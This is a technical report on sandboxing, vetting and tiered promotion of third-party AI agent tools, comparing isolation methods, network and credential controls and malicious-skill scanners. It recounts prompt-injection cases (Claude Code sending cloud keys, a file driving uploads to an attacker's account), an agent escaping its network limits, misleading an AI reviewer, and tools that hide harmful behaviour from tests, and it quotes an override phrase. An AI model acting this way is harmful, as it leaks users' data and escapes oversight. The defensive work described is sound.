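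The start-up times for virtual machines include every step until the container is running. Booting the machine is only part of that time, and *Tracekit Box* puts it in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker. Firecracker saves time partly by leaving out support for USB devices and graphics processors, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). A tool that runs its own AI model on a graphics processor therefore needs a different sandbox.

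gVisor's poor web-server result matters less for the many agent tools that spend most of their time waiting. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. The AI model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the difference. A platform that runs many tools on one machine also has to consider whether they slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found that containers and gVisor slowed down when their neighbours used memory heavily, while Firecracker did not.

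For a local tool from an unknown developer, a small virtual machine seems the best default. An MCP server can keep running for a whole session, so the user has to wait two seconds only once, and the platform can avoid that wait by keeping an idle machine ready. An operating-system sandbox suits short commands from tools that reviewers have examined. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend virtual machines for hostile code on shared computers.

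The sandbox also has to be working before anything that came with a new tool runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three reports of attacks on Claude Code through code that ran before the user had agreed to trust a folder. This happened because Claude Code acted on the folder's settings files as it started. A platform should therefore read a new tool's manifest as plain data.

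### Controlling the network

Prasakis separates protecting the computer from protecting the data inside the sandbox. Even a perfect virtual machine protects only the computer if the tool can send the sandbox's files anywhere. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file and network limits depend on each other. A tool without network limits can send out any secret it can read, and one without file limits can change files that help it escape the sandbox and regain network access.

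Limiting network and file access is safer than relying on the model to refuse harmful instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included an instruction to send cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeat runs because the request appeared to come from the user. Blocking the outgoing request or denying access to the key file would have prevented the theft every time.

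A sandbox must also enforce its network limits on programs that ignore its settings. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex, its coding agent, used settings that pointed programs at a dead connection. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a program could ignore them and connect directly. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks that account's outgoing traffic.

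When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows requests to expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. For an untested third-party tool, the sandbox should block any request to an address missing from the manifest, as it would any other undeclared action, rather than ask the user for approval, because most users can't judge whether an unfamiliar address is safe.

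Network limits can fail under a determined attack. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that reached the internet by exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

### Credentials, resource limits, logs and approvals

Keeping real credentials outside the sandbox prevents an untested tool from leaking them. Claude Code on the web keeps the user's GitHub credential outside and gives the program inside a limited one that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is changing the permitted branch of the code, then adds the real credential and forwards the request. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, gives each session a limited token that soon becomes useless if stolen and that Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.

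Resource limits stop a tool from freezing the machine or filling the disk. In Wang and Zheng's tests, Sandlock refused to start processes above the limit and terminated a program that requested too much memory. Sandlock enforces these limits by counting the program's requests, which works for ordinary bugs, but Wang and Zheng consider the kernel's built-in resource controls stronger against deliberate exhaustion.

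Logs belong outside the sandbox, where the tool can't edit them. *Tracekit Box* records and signs each decision about what may leave the virtual machine, so an outside party can verify the record later. Isolation can also hide activity from security teams. Companies testing Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges this doesn't replace live monitoring.

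Approval comes last because the other controls can make many actions reversible. Sandlock can hold a tool's file changes in a separate layer, show them to the user, and apply or discard them. It can't do the same for network requests, so those still follow the approval rules for the tool's tier.

### From a manifest to an enforced policy

Suppose a tool adds up travel expenses in euros. It needs to read a folder of receipts and fetch exchange rates from one web address. The manifest has two lines, and the platform turns them into rules that the tool can't change:

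| In the manifest | What the platform enforces |
|---|---|
| Read the folder "Receipts" | The kernel lets the tool read this folder and the system files it needs to run, and write only to a temporary folder |
| Contact the exchange-rate service | The tool has no direct network connection, and a proxy outside the sandbox forwards connections to this service only |
| Nothing else | No other files, no credentials, and the standard limits on memory, processor time and running programs |

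The platform first checks that the tool's tier allows both permissions. The user then chooses the real folder, and the platform follows any shortcuts to find its true location. Anthropic warns that checking the path before following shortcuts can let a shortcut inside the folder lead to files outside it. The platform then applies the rules and starts the tool, and any program the tool launches inherits those rules.

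If the tool tries to open a password file, the kernel blocks it and the platform logs the attempt. If the tool sends the contents of a receipt to the exchange-rate service, the request goes through because the manifest permits that connection. Sandlock can also restrict which types of request the tool can make and which pages it can request, but on encrypted connections this works only if the tool accepts a certificate that lets the proxy read the traffic. Even then, a permitted request could carry private text.

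If a manifest omits a permission the tool needs, the tool soon stops working when the sandbox enforces the manifest, but unnecessary permissions cause no errors. Reviewers can find some of these by comparing the manifest with the logs from test runs and questioning every permission the tool never used.

Most MCP servers have no manifest for a sandbox to enforce. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) had to infer which files each tool should be able to read from its description and configuration, and tool descriptions follow no standard format. A platform could require a manifest before admitting a tool. Windows has a suitable sandbox, AppContainer, for programs whose needs are known in advance. Wiesen rejected it for Codex because a coding agent may need almost any program on the machine, but that objection doesn't apply to an expenses tool.

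### The Brown University system

A manifest's accuracy depends on the developer who writes it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) proposes deriving the list of a tool's effects from its code. Its example is a tool that writes a file, as described, but also sends usage statistics to an outside server. On a confidential project, those statistics could leak information even if the developer meant no harm.

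An analysis program reads the source code without running it and lists every kind of effect the tool can have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. The list may show that a tool writes files but not which ones, because the agent supplies the location only when it calls the tool. The developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in its own small sandbox, which receives new limits with every call. A second analysis checks that every such operation has a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the limits.

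Before each call, the client checks the list of effects against the current policy, then either blocks the call or sends it with the appropriate limits. A policy might allow changes to the workspace when the user has asked for an edit, and forbid network access when the session contains confidential data. The same tool could therefore use the network in one call but not in the next.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on an MCP server for software developers. They recorded sessions with Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection. There were three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In the harmful versions, the agent saved a key in the wrong folder, a tool sent undisclosed statistics, or the agent published a project containing a secret key.

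| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with limits for each call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked a settings change that the user had requested, but it let the secret key leak. This fairly illustrates why using one policy for every situation works badly, but six cases are too few to show how often the new system would fail. The researchers chose the scenarios and supplied a suitable policy for each, and they reported no speed figures.

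Getting developers to adopt the design may be harder than building it. They have to change their tools, and the prototype works only for tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which many MCP servers use. The design also targets careless developers more than malicious ones. If the tool runs on the developer's server, the client needs hardware-backed proof that the server is running the analysed code.

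### How many approval prompts sandboxes save

Anthropic reports that an operating-system sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The agent can read files and change its workspace inside the sandbox without asking, but it has no network access by default.

OpenAI's Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, and a second AI model reviews the agent's requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three. A person would have faced three interruptions instead of 720, which is consistent with the team's overall figure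 of about 200 times fewer interruptions.

In tests on artificial cases, the reviewing model caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to steal data or run outside code, and 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped. But testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues say it should not count as a security guarantee. Fewer approval prompts don't prove that a system is safer, since a looser sandbox would also produce fewer.

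These products mainly confine commands that the agent writes itself, and third-party tools can run outside the sandbox. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Claude Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed other programs on the computer. The servers now run like any other installed software, and administrators decide which to allow. Anthropic's open-source sandbox can confine an MCP server if someone sets it up to do so.

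OpenAI's *Auto-review* covers MCP calls that need approval under the tool's own labels or the user's settings. For an untested tool, the settings are safer because the tool's developer writes the labels.

### What confinement cannot settle

A sandbox can't distinguish a good use of a permission from a bad one. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its network allowlist included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could make Claude upload the user's other files to those servers through an attacker's account. The address was on the allowlist, so the proxy let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything that anyone can do there. Its new proxy also checks that each request uses the session's own token.

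Anthropic says that in this incident the established isolation software in its products held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed. Other platforms should probably use standard components where they can and focus their testing on the components they write themselves.

Sandboxing a tool also does little to stop prompt injection through its results, which have to leave the sandbox to be useful. The poisoned calendar event was an example. Anthropic runs a small classifier over results before the main model reads them. It prefers this to checking the logs later, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary, authorised call. The classifier will miss some attacks, so the limits on the other tools still matter.

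A sandbox on the user's machine can't confine a remote tool or stop its developer from changing it after approval, so the platform's main control is over what data it sends to the tool. Anthropic advises treating any connector from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying it with fake data first.

### Controlling what flows between tools

The best way to address these problems is to control where information can go after a tool returns it. A platform can label data by its source and restrict which tools may receive it, or divide a task into stages with different permissions. Sandlock supports the second approach. One stage can read private files without network access, while another uses the network but receives only what the first stage passes on.

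Suppose a user wants to know whether a supplier's price fits a confidential budget. One stage visits the supplier's website and passes on only the price. A second stage, which has no network access, compares the price with the budget. If the website contains malicious instructions, the first stage has no access to the budget, and the instructions can do little to influence the second stage because it receives only a number from the first.

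The arrangement fails if the first stage passes on the whole page, because the instructions in it then reach the next stage too. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can access but not the content that passes between stages. Whoever designs the task also has to divide it correctly.

Useful work, however, often combines the things the platform wants to separate. If the user next asks the agent to negotiate with the supplier, the agent has to consider the budget, read the supplier's messages and send replies. A strict rule would block the task. The platform could ask the user to approve each reply, but that would bring back the prompts that sandboxes were meant to remove.

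Finer control blocks less useful work. In the Brown experiment, code analysis alone blocked all shell commands once the session contained a secret key. With limits for each call, the system could hide the file that held the key and let the agent publish the rest of the project, but someone had to tell the system which data was secret. Neither research team measured how many everyday tasks these controls would block, so a platform should measure this with its own users before making the controls mandatory.

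### How restrictions distort tests

Blocking a tool's network access during testing can hide what it would do with a connection. A malicious tool that needs to download its harmful part may look broken, and so may a legitimate tool that can't reach its own service. The log can record the address the tool tried to contact, but if the connection never opens, it won't include the data the tool would have sent.

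*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a more informative set-up, in which MCP servers run in a container that records their outgoing requests instead of blocking them all. This lets testers see which services a tool contacts and what information it sends them. Testers need test accounts and fake data because the requests may have real effects.

Isolation can also reveal that a tool is being tested. A virtual machine with generic hardware and no personal files protects the host, but a malicious tool could detect it and withhold harmful behaviour until it runs on a real computer.

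A clean record at the lowest tier is weak evidence that a tool can be trusted with network access. Before promoting a tool, testers should give it the next tier's permissions in an environment where misusing them does no harm.

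## Running the tests that earn promotion

Running the fastest promotion tests first saves time, because a tool that fails them never reaches the slower ones. Bhardwaj's scanner, SkillFortify, took about half a millisecond per skill. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that SkillSpector, a free scanner from NVIDIA, takes about 3.5 seconds. A sandbox run can take five minutes. Checking 100,000 skills one after another would take about a minute with SkillFortify, four days with SkillSpector and, at five minutes each, most of a year in the sandbox.

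### Six tests, from the manifest to live use

On its way to a higher tier, the expenses tool from the previous section might go through these tests:

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest check | Permissions the code uses but the developer didn't declare, and the reverse | Harmful use of a declared permission |
| Static scan | Known malware, hidden text, code that sends out credentials | New attacks, plain-English instructions, anything the tool downloads later |
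| Model-based reading | Instructions that don't fit the tool's stated purpose | Text in images, and text that misleads the model doing the reading |
| Instrumented sandbox run | Files the tool opens, addresses it contacts, programs it starts | Behaviour that the run didn't trigger |
| Adversarial test | Failures under hostile inputs and unusual conditions | Conditions the testers didn't think of |
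| Limited live use | Failures on real users' data | Rare or targeted attacks |

The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* scanner describes a manifest check that rates undeclared access as high severity and unused permissions as low severity. On a platform that enforces manifests, an unused permission is arguably worse, because the sandbox blocks an undeclared connection but would allow a declared but unused one as soon as a later version of the tool tried it.

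A static scan looks for known patterns, so it can't tell a warning about an attack from an attack. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, describes a plugin that SkillSpector flagged for prompt injection. The flagged line told the agent not to obey the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

In a model-based reading, a language model judges whether the instructions make sense for the tool. Suppose the expenses tool's instructions tell the agent to email every receipt to an "auditor". No code looks suspicious, but a model could notice that adding up expenses doesn't require email. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a scanner that combines several model judges with fixed rules and treats hidden instructions outside a skill's stated purpose as critical. However, the judge has to read the attacker's text, which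 could manipulate its verdict. NVIDIA's prompt includes protections against manipulation, but no prompt can guarantee that they work.

An instrumented run records what the tool does in the sandbox. In an adversarial test, testers try to make the tool fail. For example, they might give the expenses tool a receipt that contains a prompt injection, change the computer's date, or switch to another country's settings.

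Limited live use comes last because real people bear the consequences. The platform gives the tool its new permissions for a small group of volunteers, with a daily cap and a person approving each irreversible action. Real receipts will expose mistakes that no tester anticipated, but a group of 50 volunteers is unlikely to include the specific company an attacker is waiting to target.

### What each kind of evidence adds

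Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, measured how much scanning and running add to reading. They gave the same group of AI models different evidence about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

| Evidence | Malicious skills found, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and static scan | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox run | 63 | 5 |
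| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox run helped most. Static findings alone made the models less likely to label a skill malicious, and they missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. One possible reason is that the scan used tens of thousands of general-purpose rules, many of which match ordinary code. YARA, one of the scan's rule sources, raised an average of 106 alerts per harmless skill and 60 per malicious skill when run as a separate scanner.

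In each sandbox run, an AI agent read the skill and tried its safe functions for up to five minutes while software logged programs, files and network traffic. The agent skipped dangerous actions and recorded why. But a statement like "I refused to send the credentials" doesn't show that the skill asked for them, so Truong-Le and colleagues gave such statements little weight unless they could trace the request to the skill's own files.

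They also warn that a clean run doesn't prove a skill harmless, because the agent chooses which functions to try and may choose differently next time. With only 60 harmless skills tested, the full system's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

### Matching every side effect to the log

To admit a skill to the "tested" level, Metere requires the side effects that testers observe to match the log entries for approved and executed actions one to one, with none left over on either side.

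A run passes only if the changes observed between its start and end match the log entries for actions that someone approved and the runtime reports as successful. To match, the two sets must contain the same action types and targets, such as "delete, old.txt", each occurring the same number of times.

If a change has no entry, something bypassed approval. If an entry has no matching change, either the entry is false or the action failed without anyone recording it. If the runtime had approval to delete old.txt but deleted new.txt instead, both mismatches appear.

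A tool approved to write to a report can fill it with false figures and still meet the criterion, because the action and target match the approval. The criterion also misses a tool that reads private data and sends it out through an unlogged channel, because reading changes nothing. If another program alters the same files during the run, the comparison can attribute that program's changes to the tool or count an attack as an approved change.

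To apply the criterion, Metere fills a folder with files that look like company documents and runs several AI agents on it, with instructions that push them to delete, merge and alter files. A skill has to pass after every round, and changing the skill cancels the result.

Metere checked the criterion in 27,000 runs, of which 5,400 were clean and the rest contained one of four planted faults. There were no false alarms and no misses. The planted faults were the four that the criterion catches by definition, so the runs mainly show that the software makes the comparison correctly.

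A second experiment used 4,816 attacks and 4,908 legitimate requests written by AI models. The runtime, which also had a filter for leaked data, blocked 76.3% of the attacks and none of the legitimate requests. Metere attributes the misses to attempts that the models failed to turn into real attacks.

The criterion tests the log's accuracy more than the tool's trustworthiness, which is a larger problem for promotion decisions. In the 27,000 runs, the runtime approved every request. A tool could delete every file in the folder and still pass if the log recorded each deletion. A platform should require the log to match the tool's actions, but someone still has to judge whether those actions were appropriate.

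The definition also has a gap. D contains every change but S contains only irreversible actions, so an ordinary edit that the runtime could undo would count as unexplained. Logging those edits the same way as irreversible actions would fix this.

### SkillFortify's test on its own benchmark

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 program-generated skills, half of them malicious. The scanner found 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.59%) and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones.

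The scanner found none of the 8 cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under the same name as a company's private one so that the computer installs the attacker's version. It found only 4 of 8 typosquats, which imitate the name of a popular tool. A scan of one skill can't reliably catch either attack, because detecting them requires comparing its name with others. A marketplace that holds the full list of names could check for both.

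SkillFortify found 97% of the malicious skills in each of two formats, but only 84% of the malicious MCP server configurations. A configuration may contain just one command, which leaves a scanner little to examine.

The result is weaker evidence about real marketplaces than it appears. Bhardwaj built both the scanner and the benchmark, and each malicious skill contains only one type of attack. The harmless skills contain nothing that looks like an attack, but real tools routinely run other programs and contact the network, which can look like one. Bhardwaj acknowledges that harmless skills from real installations would be a harder test.

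In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that test on 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three collections, one of which was Bhardwaj's. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills at about twice the rate of malicious ones (49.9% versus 25.3%). All 272 false alarms came from one outside collection, and none came from the 90 harmless skills in Bhardwaj's own benchmark.

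The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, because Wang and colleagues gave it only each skill's main instruction file. Not having the scripts could explain some of the attacks it missed, but hardly its false alarms.

### Independent comparisons of scanners

Results for the other scanners vary just as much:

| Scanner and setting | Tested by | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
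|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, any alert counts | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 (91%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Cisco with a small language model | Truong-Le and colleagues | 68 of 80 (85%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Cisco, serious alerts only | Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector without a model, its own verdict | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 0.55% |
| SkillSpector without a model, any serious finding counts | Alfred and Bob | 9 of 10 | 41 of 107 (38%) |

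The same Cisco scanner detected 91% of malicious skills in one study and 2.5% in another. The teams tested different skills, and the first counted any alert and scanned whole skills, while the second counted only serious alerts and scanned only instruction files. A scanner's detection rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the scanner's settings and the tools tested.

Workloft, a small company, ran the SkillSpector trial on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that its agents use or could install. The scanner reported 276 serious findings. Alfred and Bob read them all and judged 269 to be false alarms. The other seven were accurate but didn't identify anything malicious. For example, two old skills told the agent to read a credentials file directly.

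The company then planted ten malicious skills, and its rule of blocking any skill with a serious finding stopped nine. The tenth contained JavaScript that sent out the computer's settings, which SkillSpector rated only as medium severity. SkillSpector's own verdict would have let four through. It adds 25 points for a high-severity finding, multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has scripts, and advises against installation only above 50, so a single high-severity finding in a script scores 32.5 and gets a caution. Ten skills written by the company itself are too few to establish a detection rate, but the 269 false alarms on tools in everyday use give a good indication of the workload.

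ramimac.me reports a similar result for eight scanners, all without language models. An AI agent examined the five highest-ranked skills from each and found no malicious ones among the 40 results. In 31 cases the scanner had correctly spotted a risky pattern that had a legitimate purpose.

Adding a language model helps only if the model is good enough. The small model made Cisco's scanner worse on both measures. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) tested one scanner with different models on 5,520 cases. With the best model, the scanner found nearly all the malicious skills, but false-alarm rates varied widely between models. The same paper introduced the benchmark, so this result also needs an outside check.

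A scanner can also raise more false alarms on tools from unfamiliar collections. Wang and colleagues trained a simple program to recognise malicious skills from their words. It flagged 9.4% of harmless skills from collections it had seen in training and 62.4% of those from collections it had not. A platform should test any scanner on the platform's own tools before relying on it.

Combining scanners is hard. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared SkillSpector, the malware service VirusTotal and a static scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Blocking every skill flagged by at least one of them would remove 52.8% of the marketplace. Blocking only the skills flagged by all three would remove 0.69%, but would miss nearly all the skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious.

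In that study, SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, but the other 192 had no SkillSpector result. The low count therefore gives almost no evidence of what SkillSpector would have missed, though Koc and colleagues partly attribute it to scanners specialising in different risks.

A more promising way to reduce false alarms is to look at where a skill comes from. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared 2,887 flagged cases with the surrounding software project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A command to delete a database, for example, makes sense in a project that manages databases. The method favours established projects, though, and the team found seven abandoned ones that an attacker could have taken over.

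### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious tools are rare. Suppose 100,000 tools include 160 malicious ones, close to the rate that reviewers confirmed in the January 2026 study of two marketplaces. A scanner that finds 92.6% of them catches about 148 and misses 12. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,840, it raises about 998 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms are real.

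The 1% is an assumption, and the rates that testers measured are mostly worse:

| Rates used | Malicious tools found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify's 92.6%, with 1% false alarms assumed | 148 | 998 | 13% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system, 85% and 8.3% | 136 | 8,320 | 1.6% |
| Alfred and Bob's SkillSpector rule, 90% and 38% | 144 | 38,257 | 0.4% |

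At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need 191 hours to check the alarms in the first row and about 1,400 hours for those in the second. People who see 99 false alarms for every real one also tend to stop looking carefully.

For half of SkillFortify's alarms to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.15%. A benchmark of 270 harmless skills is too small to establish a rate that low. A platform would need to scan about 2,000 real harmless tools without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it.

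Adding a second test raises the share of flagged tools that are malicious. Suppose reviewers look only at tools that both the first scanner and Truong-Le and colleagues' system flag. If the two make unrelated mistakes, reviewers will see about 126 malicious tools and 83 harmless ones, but they will miss 22 more attacks than with the first scanner alone. In practice the mistakes will be related, because almost any test would tend to flag a harmless password manager.

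After an alarm, a tiered system can keep the tool at the lowest tier, where it does little harm, until someone has time to review it. This is more useful than rejecting the tool, so an alarm should only delay promotion unless a reviewer confirms an attack.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Using the formula from the section on tiers, 300 independent runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence:

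1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a misread receipt but not for a payment.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble live use. Three hundred runs on the same clean receipt provide little more evidence than one. The platform should draw its test cases from the range of inputs users submit, including faded scans and receipts with foreign currencies or missing totals.

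Suppose the tool misreads every receipt from one supermarket chain, which accounts for 2% of live use. If the test set has no receipts from that chain, the tool will pass 300 runs, or 30,000, and still fail 2% of the time in live use. If testers choose 300 receipts at random from live use, the chance that none comes from the chain is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. Sampling this way largely solves the problem for accidental faults.

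### Tools that behave differently in tests

Random sampling doesn't reliably catch harmful behaviour when the developer chooses what triggers it. A malicious tool might activate only after its likely approval date, for a particular customer, or when it detects signs that it has left the sandbox. Testing would then show only harmless behaviour, however many runs it included. The dormant triggers in the January 2026 study, for example, never fired during its short test runs.

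Testers can make it harder for a tool to hide bad behaviour until testing ends. They can vary the date, location and user account, run the tool on machines that look regularly used, and repeat the tests at times the developer can't predict. Reading the code also helps, because a condition such as "only after 1 March" is visible even if the test takes place in February. For a remote tool, nobody outside the developer's company can read the code, so test calls should come from ordinary-looking accounts rather than an address the developer can recognise.

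None of this gives a number like the 1% above, so protection against a dishonest developer depends more on the permissions that the next tier withholds.

### The cost of unlimited attempts

Tests lose much of their value if a developer can retake them indefinitely. Suppose a harmful tool has an independent 10% chance of passing each time. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^n:

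| Attempts | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

To keep the chance below 5% over ten attempts, the platform would need a false-acceptance rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

Real attempts aren't independent. A fixed set of rules gives the same answer to the same file every time, so resubmitting an unchanged tool gains nothing. A language model may give a different answer on the second reading, so even an unchanged tool is worth resubmitting. A developer who learns why a tool failed can change the part that caused the failure, so later attempts may be more likely to pass than the first. The 65% could be too high or too low, and a platform that treats every submission as new can't tell which.

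The first remedy is to keep every submission and its results. When a developer resubmits a tool, reviewers should see what changed and whether the change fixed the problem or only stopped the test from detecting it. A serious finding should stay open until a person closes it, even if the new version passes every automated test. If a model-based check gives different results for the same file, the platform should keep the worst one until a person has reviewed the file.

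The second is a limit per developer. After three serious rejections, for example, further submissions could go to a human reviewer instead of the automatic tests. The limit has to apply to the person or company rather than the account. Someone with ten accounts and three attempts on each gets 30 attempts, which gives them a 96% chance in the example above. A limit per account would have achieved little on ClawHub in early 2026 because its publishing rules were loose.

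Comparing new tools with rejected ones can help link the accounts that submitted them. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,539 distinct malicious skills into 4,588 groups with similar structure, so many were variations on others. Researchers had generated some of those skills, so the overlap among real attackers' tools may differ.

Honest developers also resubmit, and given the false-alarm rates above, many of them will have done nothing wrong. Ordinary bugs shouldn't count towards the limit, and developers should be able to ask a person to overturn a serious finding. The explanation for a rejection should identify the behaviour to change, such as sending receipts to an undeclared address, without revealing the exact detection rule.

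## Learning from app-store review

App stores have dealt with repeat submissions and disguised accounts for years. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and Google was slower to start checking apps. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) reports that the early Android store had no vetting, because Google argued that "open systems win", and that Google has added more and more checks since 2012.

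The stores for Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are a closer precedent for AI tools, because they certified third-party programs for an assistant to call. Researchers also tested that certification by submitting rule-breaking programs, which provides direct evidence of how often it failed.

### From enrolment to removal

Developers have to enrol before they can submit an app for review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025. Apple's software compares each submitted app with other apps and searches it for malicious patterns, which helps human reviewers decide where to look.

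Google Play works in much the same way. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and rechecks apps after publication. Its human reviewers use generative AI models to find malicious patterns faster. Before developers submit an app, Google automatically warns them about simple faults, such as a broken link to a privacy policy.

If reviewers reject an app, the developer can change it and submit it again. Reviewers also check updates. Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, along with more than 1.2 million new apps. After publication, a store can still remove an app or close the developer's account. Apple lets developers appeal these decisions.

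Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives exact totals, and Google (2026) gives rounded ones:

| In 2025 | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | Not given |
| Stopped before publication | 2,093,244 submissions (23%) | Over 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,035 | Over 80,000 |
| Apps removed after publication | 166,899 | Not given |

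Apple's 23% is the share of submissions it rejected, not the share of apps that were dangerous. One app can account for several submissions, and most rejections weren't for safety. Apple made 1,354,418 rejections under "performance", the part of its rules that covers crashes and unfinished features, and 151,159 for safety. Apple also approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, but the figures don't show whether developers had fixed the apps or reviewers had changed their minds.

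The results of appeals are just as hard to interpret. Developers appealed against 26,305 app removals and won 423 times, or 1.6%. Apple says most of these apps were illegal or fraudulent. The low success rate could mean that the store removed the right apps or that it gave appeals too little consideration. Very few developers use the separate complaints system that EU law requires. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, which took about four days each to process.

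The number of apps Google blocks has fallen by about a quarter since 2024, when it blocked 2.36 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google credits its defences with discouraging attackers, but the number would also fall if attackers had become better at evading review. Neither company's figures include an estimate of how many violating apps reviewers miss.

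In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and were then changed to commit financial fraud. That year, reviewers rejected about 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. Apps and submissions are different units, but together the figures suggest that much of the fraud on the store appears only after approval.

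### 234 rule-breaking Alexa skills

Amazon calls Alexa's voice apps "skills" and Google called its own "actions". Both are largely unrelated to the "skills" that AI agents load, which are folders of instructions. A voice app has a front end, which lists the phrases it responds to and the kinds of information it accepts, and a back end, the code that determines its response. The platform keeps the front end, but the back end can run on the developer's own server. Reviewers therefore had no access to the back-end code, much like someone vetting a remote MCP server.

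For *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues submitted 615 voice apps between April 2019 and July 2020, each designed to break one of 55 platform rules on content and privacy. Some promoted alcohol or contained hate speech, and others collected personal information from children. The researchers made many of the violations easy to find. Some apps gave a single response and ended, while others asked for personal information in their first sentence.

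| Type of voice app | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills (82%) on the first attempt. It rejected the other 41, citing a policy violation in 32 cases and a user interface problem in nine. The researchers then changed those skills to give the forbidden response only in a later conversation, and all 41 passed, most of them on the second attempt. The 100% success rate therefore includes skills that were changed and resubmitted. The remaining 233 Google actions did not pass with the same change.

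Reviewers were inconsistent as well as lenient. The researchers submitted one skill three times, each time with hate speech in it. Amazon first rejected it under a rule that applies to all skills, then under a rule for children's skills, and certified it the third time. The researchers also submitted 20 skills from one account in ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

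Cheng and colleagues found that testers usually tried fewer than three responses and relied heavily on a form where developers declared what their skill did. The developer of one children's skill stated on the form that it did not collect personal data. The skill's records showed that a person or program on Amazon's side had entered full names during testing, but Amazon still certified it.

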